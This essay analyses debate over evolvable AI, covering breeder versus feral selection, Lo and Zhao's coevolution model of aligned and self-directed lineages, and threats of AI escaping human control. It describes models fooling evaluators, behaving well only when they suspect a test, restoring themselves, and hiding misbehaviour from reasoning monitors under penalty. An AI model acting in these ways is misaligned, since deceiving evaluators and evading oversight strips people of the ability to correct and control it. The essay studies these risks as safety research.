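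An article from Human Progress uses dogs to explain the distinction. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard. Dog breeders rarely allow a dog that attacks people to have puppies, but people have also bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals. Domestication therefore produces the traits breeders select for, which may not be harmless to everyone else.

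In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took a more worried view in the PNAS article *Evolvable AI*. *Evolvable AI* argues that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research added in a statement that selection will probably favour greater cognitive ability, which could weaken human control. The comparison with dogs is therefore of limited use, since developers compete to make AI systems more capable, not more docile.

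Boudry answered in PNAS that July with *Domesticated, not feral*. His longer essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classifies current methods of evolving AI as domestication, because people choose the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. The Huxley-Gödel Machine fits this description because, although a program picks the parents, people wrote its selection rule, chose the tests and limited the budget. Müller and his co-authors note in *Reply to Boudry* that both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat. The two sides disagree about how close it is and how much precaution an uncertain danger justifies.

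Boudry also disputes that today's models deceive in the biological sense. In *What Does AI Want?* he argues that deception in nature helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. On his account, what looks like deception is only an appearance learned from human text.

This claim is too strong for deployed models. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after users protested, so a model's effect on people can already keep it in use longer. And if developers build the next version from whichever candidate pleases its evaluators most, a candidate that fools those evaluators gains descendants. Harris's result requires only that a system's behaviour affects whether it gets copied, not that the system wants anything. Boudry's point holds better for deception that doesn't affect which models developers keep or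 build on.

Müller and his co-authors also object that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, because nobody will understand how they work inside. Boudry replies that breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is fair for ordinary traits but weaker for honesty, because language models often suspect that they are being tested, whereas dogs don't recognise a breeding trial and behave better because of it. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would pass.

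Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. He expects that people would need domesticated AI systems to hunt down any feral ones, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That offers limited comfort, because a parasite harms itself by killing a host it needs, and an AI lineage that can maintain itself would not need people.

The practical disagreement is therefore about who decides which systems get copied, and this can vary from one decision to the next. A person may start a search that automatically selects thousands of agents, or let an agent launch as many copies as its work requires. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls. One possible measure is the share of new copies and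 successors that start running without a person's approval. Successors have to be included because a lineage can also spread through new designs.

### When helping people pays

Even if people lose control over copying, AI systems may still depend on them in other ways. Lo and Zhao use a model of coevolution to ask whether this dependence would favour systems that help people. They call an instance *aligned* if it spends some of its resources on a service to people, and *self-directed* if it spends all of them on its own replication.

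Helping people gives an aligned lineage an advantage in spreading only if people direct some of the benefit back to it. If they instead use their added wealth to buy more computers for every AI system, lineages that contributed nothing benefit equally.

In the model, people restore instances after a shared fault has stopped a whole lineage at once. Alignment puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in normal times, but it saves the lineage after such a fault if people restore mainly aligned instances.

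Suppose such a failure occurs in one generation out of ten. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.5. After a failure, people restore every aligned instance and no others. If a fraction *f* of the lineage is aligned, its long-run growth factor is

(2 − 0.5f)^0.9 · f^0.1

A lineage with no aligned instances doubles until the first failure and then disappears. One that is entirely aligned grows by 44% per generation. The best mixture, 40% aligned, grows by 55%. Selection can therefore favour partial alignment over complete alignment.

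The insurance is less valuable if self-directed instances also recover. If 20% of them do, the best share of aligned instances falls from 40% to 17.5%, and at 31% or more it falls to zero. The effect is the same whether people restore them by mistake or they restore themselves. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment likewise disappears if people identify aligned instances too inaccurately, or if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves relative to people's ability to restore them.

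Growth in the number of AI systems can have a similar effect, because people have limited capacity for restoration and must divide it among more systems. If AI lineages can keep growing without restoration, alignment may eventually disappear even though the technology hasn't changed.

People also have an incentive to stop checking which systems deserve restoration. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from the alignment it encourages, so those who leave the work to others do better. Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection among people, which would be far slower than changes in AI. The problem could arise much faster among companies, which can cut spending on evaluation within a year if their competitors do.

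Direct control also has limits. If people restrict systems they judge to be self-directed, but sometimes judge wrongly, moderate penalties favour real compliance, but very strong penalties can favour systems that only appear compliant or that escape control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Alignment that depends on restrictions also erodes after people lift them, unless aligned systems have some other advantage.

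Selection may still favour too little alignment for people to survive. In the model, AI systems' self-directed activity harms people, and the harm grows with the number of systems. A shrinking human population can restore fewer systems, which weakens selection for alignment and can speed up the decline. But if AI lineages can't restore themselves, failures reduce their numbers too, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions the lineages can't drive the human population to zero.

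These conclusions depend heavily on how the model represents human growth and the harm from self-directed systems, and Lo and Zhao have no data on either. The role of restoration is easier to check. An operator could record how often failed AI systems restart without a person's involvement, and whether anyone considers a system's past behavior before restoring it.
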